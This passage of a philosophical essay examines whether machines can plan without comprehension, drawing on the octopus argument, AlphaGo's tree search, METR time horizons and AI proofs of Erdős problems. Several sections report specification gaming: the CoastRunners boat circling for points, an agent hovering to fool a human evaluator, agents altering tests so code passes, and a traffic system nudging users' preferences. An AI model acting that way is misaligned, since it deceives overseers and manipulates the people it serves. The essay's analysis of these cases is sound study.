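If comprehension means consciousness, then, machines seem able to plan without it. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, were concerned with meaning instead. They argued that a system trained only on linguistic form, the written or spoken signs themselves, has no way to learn meaning. They took meaning to involve what a speaker uses the signs to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

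They illustrated this with a clever deep-sea octopus that listens in on two people on land, who talk by sending signals under the sea. The octopus has never seen the land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which and starts to reply in one speaker's place. It can manage small talk, but then the other speaker asks how to build a coconut catapult, or what to do if a bear appears. According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), the octopus could answer convincingly only if it understood the speaker's situation, and nothing in the signals has prepared it for that.

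The octopus example is closer to what a defender of the argument needs than the Chinese Room, because the octopus fails. As *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) describes it, complicated questions would *necessarily* expose the octopus's shallow understanding. If that were true, its lack of meaning would eventually lead to a bad plan for dealing with the bear.

But the failure doesn't follow from the claim about meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the claim by itself implies nothing about how well a model will do on tasks that take place entirely in language. An octopus that had intercepted the text of every survival manual might give excellent advice about bears and still, by Bender and Koller's standard, not know what any of it meant. The same paper adds that the claim supports no strong prediction about models trained on more than text. That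 matters today because van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" for systems that may also process images and commands to tools.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) gives the main philosophical reply. It rejects the assumption that meaning depends on a connection to objects, and argues that meaning comes from conceptual role, or how a system's internal states relate to one another. The word "unicorn", for example, is meaningful although there are no unicorns. On this view, researchers would have to examine a model's internal states to determine whether it has meanings, because its training data and objective don't show this.

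Not knowing what words refer to is less of an obstacle to finding a plan than to carrying it out. Suppose the octopus works out from the signals that going from Oba to Lim takes two hours, from Lim to Tek another two, and from Oba straight to Tek five. It can find the fastest route from Oba to Tek, which goes through Lim and takes four hours, without knowing where any of these places are, because the problem requires only the relations between them. It couldn't drive the route, because it couldn't tell whether it was in Oba. Even for that, it may need only a modest addition, such as a navigation system that reports which town the car is in.

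Searle considered a similar addition when he discussed a robot with a camera and motors. He answered that he could sit inside the robot, receiving symbols from the camera and handing out symbols that move the legs, without knowing where the first came from or what the second did. This may show that cameras don't produce understanding, but the robot would still get across the room.

Other writers think that the octopus isn't as cut off as it seems. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that the words in training text are still tied to things in the world because they come from people who used them to talk about those things. Similarly, someone who knows only Ada Lovelace's name can ask who she was, and the question is about her. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews experimental findings that researchers can precisely map the lists of numbers that language models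 use to represent words onto those that vision models produce, and so retrieve the right visual concept from text alone. Apparently, text carries a good deal of information about how the visible world is organised. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that somebody with access to images had to provide the other half of the mapping.

### Saba's argument about subgoals

Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, gives the most explicit argument from lack of comprehension to lack of planning, in his post for the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. By harm he doesn't mean what a hurricane does, or a knife in somebody's hand. He means harm that an intelligent system decides on. His argument runs roughly as follows:

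1. To cause such harm, a system must devise a plan for a harmful goal.
2. The goal has subgoals *g₁, g₂, …, gₙ*.
3. Before the system moves on to *g₂*, it must know that it has accomplished *g₁*.
4. To know that, it must know what is true now that wasn't true before.
5. A language model can't decide what is true and what isn't.
6. Therefore a language model can't cause such harm.

After its first step, Saba's argument doesn't depend on the goal being harmful. If it works, a language model also can't fix a bug, book a trip, or do anything else that requires finishing one thing before starting the next. We can therefore test the argument on harmless tasks, which is to Saba's credit.

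The first step leaves out harm that nobody intends, which is what worries Hibbard. The second is true of any plan of reasonable length.

The third is too strong as it stands. Someone can post an invitation and start cooking for the party before knowing that the invitation has arrived. Conventional planning programs complete the whole plan before any action is carried out. Once such a program has added *load* to its plan, it treats the package as in the truck, because the description of *load* lists that as an effect. If the world behaves as described, a machine can carry out the plan without checking the results and still succeed.

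Saba does have a point when actions can fail. If a plan has 100 steps, each step fails 5% of the time, and a single failure ruins the plan, a machine that never checks its work will succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the machine checks every step and retries once after a failure, a step goes wrong only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.25%. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. This assumes that the check is always right and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Neither will be quite true in practice, but checking still makes a large difference to long plans.

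A check doesn't require knowledge in Saba's sense. He thinks that a system must have mental states to know anything, and that "I know" doesn't apply to something that only multiplies and adds. Suppose a robot loads the truck, which has a weight sensor in its floor. The robot is programmed to drive if the sensor reads at least ten kilos and otherwise to try loading again. As long as the sensor is reliable, the robot will almost never leave without the package, whether or not it has beliefs, because the reading depends on whether the package is there.

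Saba can't easily rely on Searle here. Searle ridiculed the computer scientist John McCarthy for writing that thermostats can have beliefs, but a thermostat switches off the heating when the room is warm enough. Either Searle is right that it believes nothing, in which case detecting that a goal has been reached doesn't require belief, or McCarthy is right and even very simple machines can have beliefs.

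A better defence of the fourth step is that the robot's designer chose both the subgoal and the test for it. A system that comes up with its own subgoals must also come up with its own tests, which is much harder than reading a sensor. No sensor can detect whether a business partner trusts you or whether a rival has noticed your plans. This is a serious difficulty for any ambitious plan, but people face it too and often get it wrong. The system needs functional comprehension to choose evidence well, and that comes in degrees.

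Saba supports the remaining step, the fifth, by saying that language models take in text and can't decide which fragments of it are true. He attributes this to how neural networks are built and trained, so he doesn't expect larger models to do better. Even if he is right, this doesn't support the step, because a model that can't judge between texts may still be able to check a fact by observation. An archivist may be unable to tell which of two medieval chronicles is accurate and still be able to tell whether the kettle has boiled. Likewise, a model might have absorbed contradictory claims about whether some piece of software works and be unable to decide between them from memory, but it can settle the question if it can run the software and read any error message.

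### Whether language models are still passive

Saba would say that a language model can't run anything. He calls it a "passive statistical mesh" that can't decide what is true outside itself. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot that could only answer questions, but it doesn't fit the agents van Duijn and colleagues describe, which by definition act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt.

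When someone asks such an agent to repair a program, the model might first produce a command to run the program's tests. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. If the result lists two failures, the model produces a change to the code, and the harness applies it and runs the tests again. Once no failures remain, the model goes on to the next part of the job. Each step depends on the test results, which depend on the state of the program. The agent is using the test results as the robot used its weight sensor, except that the model also chose the test.

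Saba's conclusion is about what these systems can do, and people use the model and the harness together. It is therefore a weak defense to say that the model itself is still passive because it only turns text into text while the harness acts. A brain also needs a body to lift anything. A more relevant objection is that the model may misread a result, declare success without checking, or alter a test so that the program passes. These failures can all happen, and they make an agent unreliable to a degree that we can measure.

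METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes one such measurement, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

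Saba wrote his post with GPT-4 in mind, and its time horizon of 3.5 minutes was too short for any elaborate scheme. But he thought the problem lay in the kind of system and that scale wouldn't help. If he were right that language models can't tell whether they have finished a step, it would be very surprising for them to complete tasks that take a person several hours, since something usually goes wrong during tasks that long.

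In March 2026, METR reported a correction to its statistical model that lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. It also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview shows little more than that the model is too capable for those tasks to measure. Saba's fifth step still fails despite these problems, because taking 20% off the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 leaves more than four hours.

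The horizon measure itself has more important limitations. At its 50% horizon a model fails half the time, which is poor for anyone who needs a plan to work on the first attempt. Most of METR's tasks also involve software, where it's unusually easy to check whether a step has succeeded, so a long horizon on them is weak evidence about plans that depend on what other people believe or intend. It also doesn't show whether the model worked out its steps or recalled them from similar tasks in its training data.

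### Whether mathematics rules it out

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that no trend of this kind can lead to human-level intelligence. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system with the full range of human abilities, is mathematically impossible. In Rapaport's reconstruction, the core of their argument is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
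2. This takes a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems in this way.
4. Therefore AGI is impossible, and so is any machine that surpasses us.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if, among other things, its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, and averaging over many cases loses information that matters. Coin tosses aren't complex in this sense, because you can learn all there is to know about the next toss from ten thousand others. In a conversation, a remark from an hour ago can change what "yes" means now, and you can't discover that by averaging over other conversations. Landgrebe and Smith infer that no body of data is adequate for a machine to learn to converse.

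Unlike Searle, they argue about what machines can *do*. If they are right, machines will never have human-level comprehension, even in the functional sense, and the defender's second premise holds.

Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot": that no known method can model a complex system, and the much stronger claim that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the stronger one, and they compare it to the halting problem, the task of determining for any program whether it will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve the halting problem by showing that assuming one does leads to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They survey existing methods and find that each falls short. They also cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg as having ruled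 out the necessary revolution in mathematics, to which Rapaport responds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

His other objection seems to me to do more damage, because it works even if the brain is forever beyond exact modelling.

People drive, talk and make plans with very incomplete models of the world, so an AGI shouldn't need a perfect one. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport thinks the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents. He also doesn't see why a machine would have to emulate a brain when it could produce similar results in some other way.

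Landgrebe and Smith argue against approximate models on the grounds that their results deviate exponentially from reality. That would ruin the plans of a machine that plans far ahead without making new observations. If its prediction is off by 1% and the error doubles with every step, it will be off by 128% after seven steps. But if the machine observes the world after every second step, and each observation brings the error back to 1%, the error never exceeds 4%. People do much the same. We rarely know how a negotiation or a long journey will go, so we plan a little way ahead, see what happens and revise.

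None of this shows that AGI is possible. Rapaport argues only that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved it impossible, and a practical obstacle can last for a very long time. A defender of their argument could make the weaker claim that machines won't reach human-level comprehension with current methods. That is a forecast, and such forecasts can quickly become outdated. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data for a neural network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. In July 2023, Rapaport was already suggesting that ChatGPT arguably gives such responses, though he distinguished processing language from understanding it.

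## The view that learned systems can make plans nobody wrote

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that comprehension mostly comes from competence. People usually suppose the reverse, for example that an architect can design a sound building because she understands buildings. Nature is full of what Dennett called "competence without comprehension", and he thought that comprehension itself develops by degrees out of competences that involve none.

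One of Dennett's examples is a termite mound that looks much like the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had drawings, and reasons for them, before the builders started, but the termites have no architect. They build the mound by each responding to what they find around them. Natural selection produced this behavior without any understanding of building, by preserving what happened to work. Dennett saw the same pattern in computing. A "computer" used to be a person who knew arithmetic, until Turing showed how a machine could do the sums without knowing what arithmetic is.

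This sort of competence is narrow, though, and termites that build excellent mounds can't build a bridge. A defender of the argument can add that termites don't plan their mounds at all, because no termite compares two designs and picks the one that would stay cooler. Natural selection shaped the design over millions of years, as some colonies survived and others died. So the termite example shows that a good design doesn't need a designer who understands it, but not that anything can plan without understanding.

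Dennett also described creatures that come closer to planning. These creatures, which he named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can test an action in an inner model of their surroundings and reject it if it turns out badly there, while other animals can only try the action and suffer the result. For example, a cat might look at a gap, predict that it would fall, and decide not to jump.

This suggests that planning requires a model that predicts well enough what a system's actions would lead to, and a way of choosing among actions by those predictions. Critics of the argument say that neither has to be conscious or written by hand. If having such a model counts as functional comprehension, then some machines comprehend and premise 2 is false. Otherwise, planning doesn't require comprehension and premise 1 is false.

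### How a search produces a plan

Conventional planners such as Scorpion Maidu have both ingredients, but people write the model for them. Game-playing programs show how much of this work training can take over.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The rules are short, so predicting what a move does to the board is much easier than choosing one. With about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns, there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how their program AlphaGo used neural networks to examine only a tiny fraction of these sequences.

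The *policy network* estimates how likely an expert human player would be to choose each move. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the expert's move in 57% of positions it hadn't seen. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on one position from each of 30 million games that the program had played against itself. The errors were now 0.226 and 0.234, so the network was almost as accurate on new positions as on those it had trained on.

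To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many trials. Each trial starts from the current position and follows a line of possible moves until it reaches a position at the edge of what the program has explored. AlphaGo evaluates that position, partly with the value network and partly by quickly playing the game out to the end. It then adds the result to the average of every move along the line. At each position *s* on the way, the trial takes the move *a* with the highest score:

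score(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average evaluation from trials that have gone through the move. It runs from −1, a certain loss for the player choosing, to +1, a certain win.
- *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of trials that have gone through the move so far.
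- *N*(*s*) is the total number of trials through all the moves at that position.
- *c* is a constant, chosen by people, that sets how much the second half of the formula counts.

The second half is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours or that have had few trials. The bonus shrinks as a move is tried more often, so the choice depends increasingly on the evaluations. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most trials. Its successor AlphaZero uses the same formula, except that *c* grows during the search, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains.

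### A search that overrules the expected move

Suppose there are three possible moves. Most people would play A, and the policy network gives it a probability of 0.7. B gets 0.2, and C, which looks odd, gets 0.1. Let *c* be 1, and let untried moves start with *Q* = 0. All three scores are zero at first, so let the first trial go to A. For simplicity, suppose every trial through A returns an evaluation of 0.05, every trial through B returns −0.1, and every trial through C returns 0.6. The program has none of these evaluations until it runs the trials.

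Eight of the first nine trials go to A and one goes to B. The scores are then:

| Move | *P* | Trials | *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.7 × 3 / 9 = 0.233 | 0.283 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 × 3 / 2 = 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

C narrowly gets the tenth trial, purely because nobody has tried it. The trial returns 0.6, which lifts C's score to about 0.76, while A's is about 0.30. The next trials therefore go to C as well. After 49 trials the scores are:

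| Move | *P* | Trials | *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.7 × 7 / 9 = 0.544 | 0.594 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 × 7 / 2 = 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.1 × 7 / 41 = 0.017 | 0.617 |

If the search stops here, the program plays C, which has had 40 of the 49 trials. If the tenth trial had returned −0.6 instead, C's score would have dropped to about −0.44 and the eleventh trial would have gone back to A. The program plays C because of the positions it predicts will follow, which distinguishes a plan from a lucky sequence of moves.

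In a real game the evaluations vary, because later trials go deeper and include different replies. The line with the most trials is the program's forecast of how the game will continue. Silver and colleagues show one such forecast from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion. Fan Hui didn't play the reply AlphaGo had forecast, but in his commentary afterwards he said he preferred it to his own.

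People's choices still affect what such a search finds. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) counts untried moves as losses. With that setting, C would start at −1 instead of 0, and the search in the example would run more than a hundred trials before trying it. A programmer can therefore make a program more or less likely to discover odd moves without knowing what those moves are.

### Replacing the parts that people supply

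AlphaZero learns without human games, so the defence that a defender might offer for AlphaGo, that people taught it what to look for, doesn't apply. It plays itself and trains its policy network to match the share of search trials that each move received. In the example, this would push the probability of C from 0.1 towards 40/49, or about 0.82. C, at first an unlikely move, would then be the expected one when the next search starts.

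*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that this only works if the evaluations are good enough. If the value network mistakenly gave 0.6 to a losing move, the same procedure would train the program to play it.

People still give AlphaZero a model of the game. According to *Beyond Games* (2023), a later program, MuZero, showed that a system can learn this model from experience too. MuZero turns the current situation into a list of numbers and uses a learned network to predict how an action would change them. It then searches through a tree of imagined actions using a similar selection rule, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). MuZero learns both the model and the evaluation through training, but people still write the search procedure, the training procedure and the reward.

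Critics are still right that these programs are narrow. A network trained only on Go can't deliver a package, however many Go moves it searches. This limits what the programs can plan about, but it doesn't show that they aren't planning.

### Move 37

In March 2016, a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Move 37, which Delacroix denied was original, came in the second game. David Silver, who led the project, said afterwards that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand.

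People had programmed the rules of Go, the search, the networks' layout and the reward for winning. Through training, the policy network had learned to predict which moves people play, and the value network had learned to estimate which positions win. AlphaGo found move 37 during the game by searching from the position on the board. Nobody had programmed the move, and the networks didn't already recommend it, since the program estimated that a person would be very unlikely to play it.

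The human games may have contributed more than this suggests. Silver and colleagues found that, in the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the policy network trained on human games guided the search better than a stronger network trained further through self-play. They presumed this was because people consider a more diverse range of promising moves. So even a move that hardly any person would play may have come partly from the variety in human play.

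Nobody wrote AlphaGo's move 37 into its program. The move was probably part of a plan absent from the training data, though a self-play game may have contained something similar. AlphaGo was still pursuing the goal its makers gave it, which was to win.

### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that did something its makers didn't want. In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along it. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI trained the agent to get a high score, assuming this would mean finishing the race.

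The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, discusses the boat race in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), which concludes that AGI is an unscientific myth. He traces the myth to fallacies that include crediting machines with goals, desires and a drive for self-preservation. He says in Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* that people always direct or train AI towards a goal, and that when it seems to disregard instructions, the instructions were inconsistent. He attributes the boat's circling to a glitch in the reward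 rather than to autonomy.

Mueller is right that the boat didn't invent its goal. OpenAI gave it the goal of scoring points, and it did so. "Inconsistent" doesn't quite describe the problem, though. The reward was consistent, but it rewarded something other than what the researchers wanted, and they found this out only by watching the agent.

Critics care about how the agent got its points. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) puts the boat's behaviour and move 37 on the same spectrum, because in both cases a learning system found a novel way to achieve the objective that people had specified. People admire the solution if the objective matches what they want and call it a glitch if it doesn't. A correct reward doesn't fully explain move 37, because it leaves out how the program found the move, and a faulty reward doesn't fully explain the boat's circling for the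 same reason.

The two readings are compatible, and Mueller and his critics can agree on everything that happened in the lagoon, because they mean different things by "beyond the programming". Mueller means pursuing a goal nobody gave, which the boat didn't do, while his critics mean taking steps nobody wrote, which it did.

It is less clear that the boat's circling was a plan. AlphaGo's program explicitly compares future positions, but OpenAI doesn't mention any search in its account of the boat race. Training may have strengthened whichever movements earned points until the agent had an effective habit. In that case, it resembles the termites more than the cat at the gap. Researchers have used chess networks to study the separate question of whether a network can look ahead without a search written around it. The boat race is therefore good evidence that learned systems find means nobody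 foresaw, but weaker evidence that they plan.

Mueller and the critics disagree about how easily people can correct such behaviour. Mueller says that if a machine does something wrong, computer scientists can reprogram it. That was easy enough in a game, where OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. But Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to grasp an object and instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person giving the feedback. They also point out that a slight error in the objective may do no harm until an algorithm is good enough to exploit it. If so, correcting a weak system gives only limited reassurance about a stronger one.

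Wiener applied his warning about purposes to machines that learn to fight from war games. With the wrong rules for winning, such a machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. The boat also won such a victory, but little was at stake, and the researchers could watch everything it did and change the reward.

### Problems nobody had solved

Go is a small domain with exact rules, and a program's training can cover an enormous number of positions similar to those it will face. Open mathematical problems are a harder test of novelty because a system has no complete solution to recall. Searching for a proof is also a lot like planning, since you start from what is known and try to reach a given statement using only steps that logic allows.

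AI systems solved several open problems in 2026, but announcements of these successes are hard to interpret because, as the mathematician Terence Tao has noted, people announce successes and keep quiet about failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tom Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom (2026) set out to measure how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for posing hundreds of them. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he found most interesting and difficult. He wanted each solution to be worthy of a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

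Each of five AI models got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access or human guidance, but they could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, settled two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

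The budget was approximate because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices. The software calculated Astra's costs at another model's rates, and its failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by leaving out a third solution, which had cost $405. In less systematic attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once. Of the 63 conjectures it never solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

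One of the two successes within the budget concerns the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two different members of a set of *n* whole numbers. For {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes must grow at least in proportion to log *n*, and Erdős asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least in proportion to √*n*, which is a large improvement. For a million numbers, log *n* is about 14 and √*n* is 1,000, though the actual bounds multiply both by constants.

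The solution that cost $405 settled what Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", which dates from 1931. The problem is how small the largest number in a set can be if no two different selections from the set have the same total. Doubling works, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} is slightly better because its largest number is 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for any fraction you pick, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

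### What the proofs count for

Astra is very unlikely to have recalled these proofs. Nobody knew a proof or disproof of any of the 68 conjectures as of August 2026, and Epoch AI gives June 2026 as the latest published training data cutoff for any model it tested. Astra also solved the problem about primes in all four of its attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that the four proofs contain three distinct arguments. A recalled proof would presumably have been the same each time.

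Absence from the training data is a modest standard of novelty, however. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small tweak everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. Experts can take a long time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea. These points bear on whether Astra is a great mathematician, but a plan can be novel in the sense used here even if every step is familiar.

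Confidence in the proofs rests on a checking program, which accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the statement Epoch AI supplied and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. The program can't check whether that statement matches what Erdős meant. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18, which Bloom reviewed, and Epoch AI said in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that it was seeking further expert review. Bloom has written short explanations of the five solutions, but he calls these explanations placeholders because mathematicians haven't yet properly understood the proofs.

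The results also show that this ability was unreliable. Even Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures under the fixed budget, and Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon". The failures may overstate the models' weakness in mathematics, because the models had to write their proofs in Lean as well as find them. An OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result not yet in Lean's library.

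Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The list includes solutions by people as well as AI, with no fixed budget, so 17 out of 68 isn't a success rate for any model. The fixed-budget test remains better evidence of how often a given model succeeds.

The earlier complaint about narrowness is weaker here than it was for AlphaGo, because the same general-purpose models can also write software and discuss history. But mathematics gives a planner unusual help, since the rules are exact and a program such as Lean can check for certain whether the plan has worked. A model that is good at finding proofs could be much worse at planning a negotiation, where the steps can't be checked this way.

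### Whose goals they are

In 2026, AI companies reported several incidents in which agents acted outside their assigned tasks. A defender of the view that machines don't go beyond their programming can accept these incidents, the proofs and move 37, and still point out that the ultimate goal came from people every time. People chose Go for AlphaGo and decided that Erdős's problems were worth giving to Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is the harder part. The argument that people supply the goals is the most defensible version of the view, and it is close to Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are at most derived from the programmer's.

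One weakness of this position is that people don't directly install a goal in a learned system. They reward behaviour and hope that training produces a system that pursues the goal they had in mind. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin, and it learned to behave as if its goal were to reach the end of the level. In training, reaching the coin also meant reaching the end, so the agent earned the same reward whichever goal it pursued. The agent may have had only a habit of heading that way rather than a goal, but if it did have a goal, it wasn't the one the researchers meant to give it.

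Critics' main reply, though, is about intermediate goals. To disprove Erdős's 1931 conjecture, Astra constructed a sequence of matrices (grids of numbers) with particular properties, and then built the sets from them. Nobody had asked for the matrices. They served a goal that people had set, but those people didn't know that reaching it would involve the matrices. Mathematicians sometimes find it harder to work out which intermediate statements to prove than to prove them, so this part of the work matters.

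Outside mathematics, a planner's intermediate goals can matter to people more than its final one. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic-directing system whose goal is to satisfy its users' preferences. It could give good directions, or it could nudge people to choose destinations that are easier to reach. The second method serves the goal people gave the system, so the defender's principle still holds. But it would also change what people want, so the next goals they gave the system would come partly from the system itself.

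## Can storing information be told apart from comprehending it?

According to premise 2, machines accumulate and process information but don't comprehend it. In people, the difference is often easy to see. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the movements of the planets for two decades, more precisely than anyone before him. Johannes Kepler derived three laws from these records, one of which is that every planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Kepler could use his laws to calculate where Venus would be next, instead of only looking up where Brahe had recorded it.

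Kepler described the motion of the planets briefly, but brevity alone doesn't show that he comprehended it. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The new book is also much shorter, but it teaches nobody anything about the planets. A good account of comprehension has to explain what Kepler had that the stenographer lacked, preferably in a way that people can check in a machine.

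### Connections, compression and models

Philosophers such as Stephen Grimm treat comprehension as a grasp of how a subject's parts relate to each other. Jonathan Kvanvig, whom Queloz and Beckmann quote, similarly says it involves seeing conceptual and explanatory connections between items of information. Grimm and Alison Hills also stress that this grasp lets people handle new cases and questions about what would happen if things were different, such as which towns would lose their trains if a bridge closed.

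This fits how people use the word, but "grasping" is almost a synonym of "comprehending", so we can't use the account to find out whether a machine has grasped anything.

Many mathematicians and computer scientists prefer a criterion for comprehension that they can measure. Gregory Chaitin summarized their view as "comprehension is compression". The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defends a version in which people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can generate useful information about it from a shorter description.

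This view matters for language models because predicting and compressing are closely related. If a model gives an outcome probability *p*, recording that outcome takes −log₂ *p* bits. A word given probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word given probability 1/1,024 takes ten. So a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at compressing it. Ilya Sutskever, one of the leading designers of today's AI models, argues that predicting text well enough requires understanding the reality behind it. Predicting how a detective story ends, for instance, takes some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in it.

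The stenographer is a counterexample to Chaitin's slogan, and Queloz and Beckmann respond by separating comprehension from compression. On their account, comprehending a subject means having an internal model that mirrors relations in the subject and supports predictions about it. Because nobody needs to store what they can predict, compression is a by-product of the model, which they call its "shadow".

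Kepler exploited regularities in the motion of the planets, while the stenographer exploited regularities in the way astronomers write. A program that creates .zip files is like the stenographer. It finds strings that recur, and researchers have even used such a program to generate (rather noisy) new data, but it has no model of what the text is about. Compression alone therefore doesn't show that a language model comprehends. We also need to know whether the model exploits regularities in the text or in the things the text describes.

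### Counting the bits

The idea of a shorter description has an exact form. Let *L*(*D*) be the number of bits needed to list some data *D* outright. Let *L*(*H*) be the number needed to state a hypothesis *H* about the data, and *L*(*D*|*H*) the number needed to record whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*) < *L*(*D*)

Addition modulo 113, for example, means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 110 and 5 give 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities, which takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to record, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits.

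The rule "Add the numbers. Subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more." has 56 characters. At 8 bits per character, that is 448 bits, and the rule leaves nothing unexplained. Less complete rules lie in between:

| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits for what it leaves unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so every answer is listed | 0 | 87,100 | 87,100 |
| "Order doesn't matter." | 168 | 43,900 | 44,100 |
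| "Add the numbers." | 128 | 43,200 | 43,300 |
| The full rule | 448 | 0 | 448 |

Someone who has noticed only that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so that 5 + 110 equals 110 + 5, can discard nearly half of the table. Someone who adds the two numbers but never subtracts 113 from the sum gets 6,441 answers right and has to list the other 6,328. So this measure comes in degrees, as comprehension seems to.

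The table also grows much faster than the rule. If we replace 113 with 1,009, the table needs more than a million answers and about 10 million bits, while the rule becomes two characters longer.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme lookup table, a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply. Within that length it would talk as well as a person, but hardly anyone would say that it comprehends the conversation. This makes a strong case that good behaviour isn't the same as comprehension, which is why, in model-based accounts, comprehension also depends on how a system produces its answers.

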